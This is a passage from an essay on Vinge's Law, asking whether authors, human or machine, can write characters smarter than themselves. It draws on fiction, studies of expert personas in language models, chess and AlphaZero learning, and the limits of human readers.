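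Ultron gains much less. He wins over Wanda Maximoff by playing on her hatred of Tony Stark, which takes some understanding of people, and then forgets that she can read minds. The models' mistakes in the exam form a pattern, since most involve pictures. An author who wants to use this excuse should give a character a particular weakness, show it early and keep to it, because a weakness that appears only when the heroes need help still makes for an idiot plot.

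The excuse also has a limit, because a superintelligence is supposed to excel at nearly everything and so can have only a few gaps. The models in the exam are not superintelligent, so their mistakes are a better guide to characters who are brilliant in some ways than to those who are supposed to be brilliant in nearly every way.

### Smarter at what?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object more broadly that minds don't fall on a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar argument in 2017 against the idea of an AI "smarter than humans".

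Whether a character is "smarter than the author" depends on how much weight each ability gets, and Vinge's Law does not specify the weights. Suppose an author scores 9 out of 10 for conversation, 3 for chess and 5 for mathematics, and a character scores 4, 10 and 8. If the three abilities count equally, the character leads 22 to 17. If conversation counts three times as much as each of the others, the author leads 35 to 30.

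If the character scored higher on all three, it would be ahead however they were weighted. A superintelligence would come close to that, so the objection doesn't make the idea of one meaningless. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt we will get such a mind. They think machines will keep combining superhuman strengths with surprising weaknesses, and that people will stay ahead at some things as long as machines are built so differently from us. A reader can reject this forecast and still accept that today's machines don't fit on one scale.

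The objection does make Vinge's Law more exact. An author needs help only with the kinds of thinking that the character does better and the story spells out. Banks could write the Minds' conversation well because he was good at conversation, and he left out their mathematics. A novelist who was also a grandmaster could write excellent chess for a character who was otherwise not very intelligent.

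Strange minds are also hard to depict for a reason that has little to do with how clever the author is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that we struggle even to understand what an octopus is trying to do, because it lives so differently from us, and they consider AI stranger still. They think the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily we fail to appreciate what it is doing. Chiang's Leon, Vinge's Blight and Agent-5 are all much better than people at roughly the things people already value. None of them is as peculiar as a machine that can help settle a mathematical question open since 1859 and then get stuck on a neon sign. A writer in 1990 could have invented such a machine without any special knowledge, but readers would probably have thought its failure with the sign was the author's mistake.

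### Telling a machine to be a genius

Language models also write stories, and people often ask them to play experts, so we can test Vinge's Law on authors that aren't human. If a model gave better answers when told it was a genius, it might seem able to create a character smarter than itself.

In December 2025, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School tested how personas affect a model's accuracy on difficult academic questions. They reported in *Prompting Science Report 4* (2025) that telling a model it was a world-class physics expert did not reliably make it more accurate, but telling it to be a layperson, a young child or a toddler often made it less accurate. We would expect this asymmetry from Vinge's Law, since an author can write someone less able more easily than someone more able. Keyes relied on this when he started Charlie Gordon's reports so far below his readers'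 level.

Other experiments have given more mixed results. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models from 2024 on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference. One large model, Llama-3.1-70B, improved on 37 per cent of the tasks when it played a specialist in the subject of each question. Another, Gemma-2-27b, got worse on 22 per cent and better on 11 per cent when the speciality was very narrow.

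Irrelevant details also affected the same models' performance. Giving a model a name or a favourite colour could lower its score by almost 30 percentage points. Human novelists don't usually get worse at arithmetic when a character's favourite colour changes, so these failures are specific to machine authors and are not examples of Vinge's Law.

A persona may improve a model's manner more than its knowledge. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports that in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), expert roles helped with tasks that depend on responding in the way people want but hurt performance on tasks that require recalling facts. It also compares answers to the same task with and without a persona, checking for greater depth and for real-world details that the model has no basis for. Hollywood writers face a similar problem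 with genius characters, because it is easier to make a character sound like an expert than to come up with expert ideas.

In *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, Wharton researcher Lennart Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that people had expected personas to help a lot when language models first appeared, but that "it matters less today." This may be because early models imitated many kinds of writers and needed a hint about which kind to choose, while current ones are trained to give a good answer without one.

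If so, even a large improvement would not have broken Vinge's Law. A model that solves a problem when told to be a genius already had the ability, and the instruction only brought it out. Similarly, a novelist who gives a witty character a sharper reply than he has ever managed at a party still thought of it himself.

A machine author can also use the old method of spending more time on a problem than the character does. The best models in Humanity's First Exam could solve every problem given several tries, but were less reliable on a single try. A model that wrote several drafts of a character's answer and kept the right one could create a character who never got these problems wrong, even though the model sometimes does. The model would need a way to tell which draft was right, which is easy for a proof in Lean and hard for a clever political speech.

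### Pupils who outplay their teachers

Zhang and colleagues' chess network seems to be a clearer exception, because it outplayed the amateurs it had learned from. If we think of those players as having authored its moves, it was smarter than all of them.

Zhang and colleagues proved mathematically that a model can gain in this way by nearly always choosing the move it considers most probable. A simplified case with three players shows why. Suppose a position offers one good move and one bad one, and each player independently finds the good one with probability p. The move that most of them choose will be good with probability

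3p² − 2p³.

If three people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. But if each has a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right only about 35 per cent of the time. Pooling therefore removes a mistake only when most people wouldn't make it. Almost no human player would have played Move 37, so a program that always followed the majority of human players would not have found it.

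AlphaZero learned without depending on human players. It tried moves, learned which ones led to wins, and went far beyond anything its programmers could have shown it. They designed its learning method, and it found the moves itself. Vinge's Law limits the thoughts that authors can write down themselves, but it doesn't prevent people from building a machine, or raising a child, that thinks of better ones.

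A future novelist could therefore ask a superhuman AI to write the character, an option Campbell could not have offered Vinge. The AI would then be the author of at least the difficult parts, and the novelist, somewhat like Alpöge, would choose the direction and try to follow its reasoning.

### When the reader can't keep up

A superhuman author would still be writing for human readers. This would not be much of a problem if the character's best idea were like AlphaZero's bishop move, because readers could enjoy an idea they would never have had. Such a book might be better than anything by a human author on the same subject, and it could be full of new plans that were easy to follow once explained.

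If the idea were like the Riemann proof, readers would have to take it on trust. They would have better grounds for trust than Stapledon's readers because they could ask a computer to check the proof, while Stapledon's readers have only Fido's word that John's inventions worked. On the page, however, the proof and the inventions would look much the same. Like Chiang in "Understand", the AI would probably give the reader a piece of the reasoning that is easy to follow and summarise the rest.

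If nobody could follow an idea or check it, readers could not tell a superhuman author from a bad one. A character's advice on how to run a country might be a thousand years ahead of current thinking or it might be nonsense, and a human editor would be right to ask for changes in either case.

So the reader's limit becomes more important when the author is an AI, but that limit is less fixed than the author's. A few worked examples helped grandmasters find some of AlphaZero's moves, and mathematicians are using AI to study a proof that AI helped to find. A superhuman author might be a superhuman teacher too, and could spend the first half of a novel preparing readers for an idea in the second. Novelists already do this in a small way. Yudkowsky taught his readers about partial Transfiguration, Harry's power to transform part of an object, long before Harry needed it.

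An AI author would face the same limit if it wanted to write about a mind superior to its own. Lem imagined this in *Golem XIV*, where Golem has to describe Honest Annie from below, as Watson describes Holmes, while keeping the description simple enough for a human audience.
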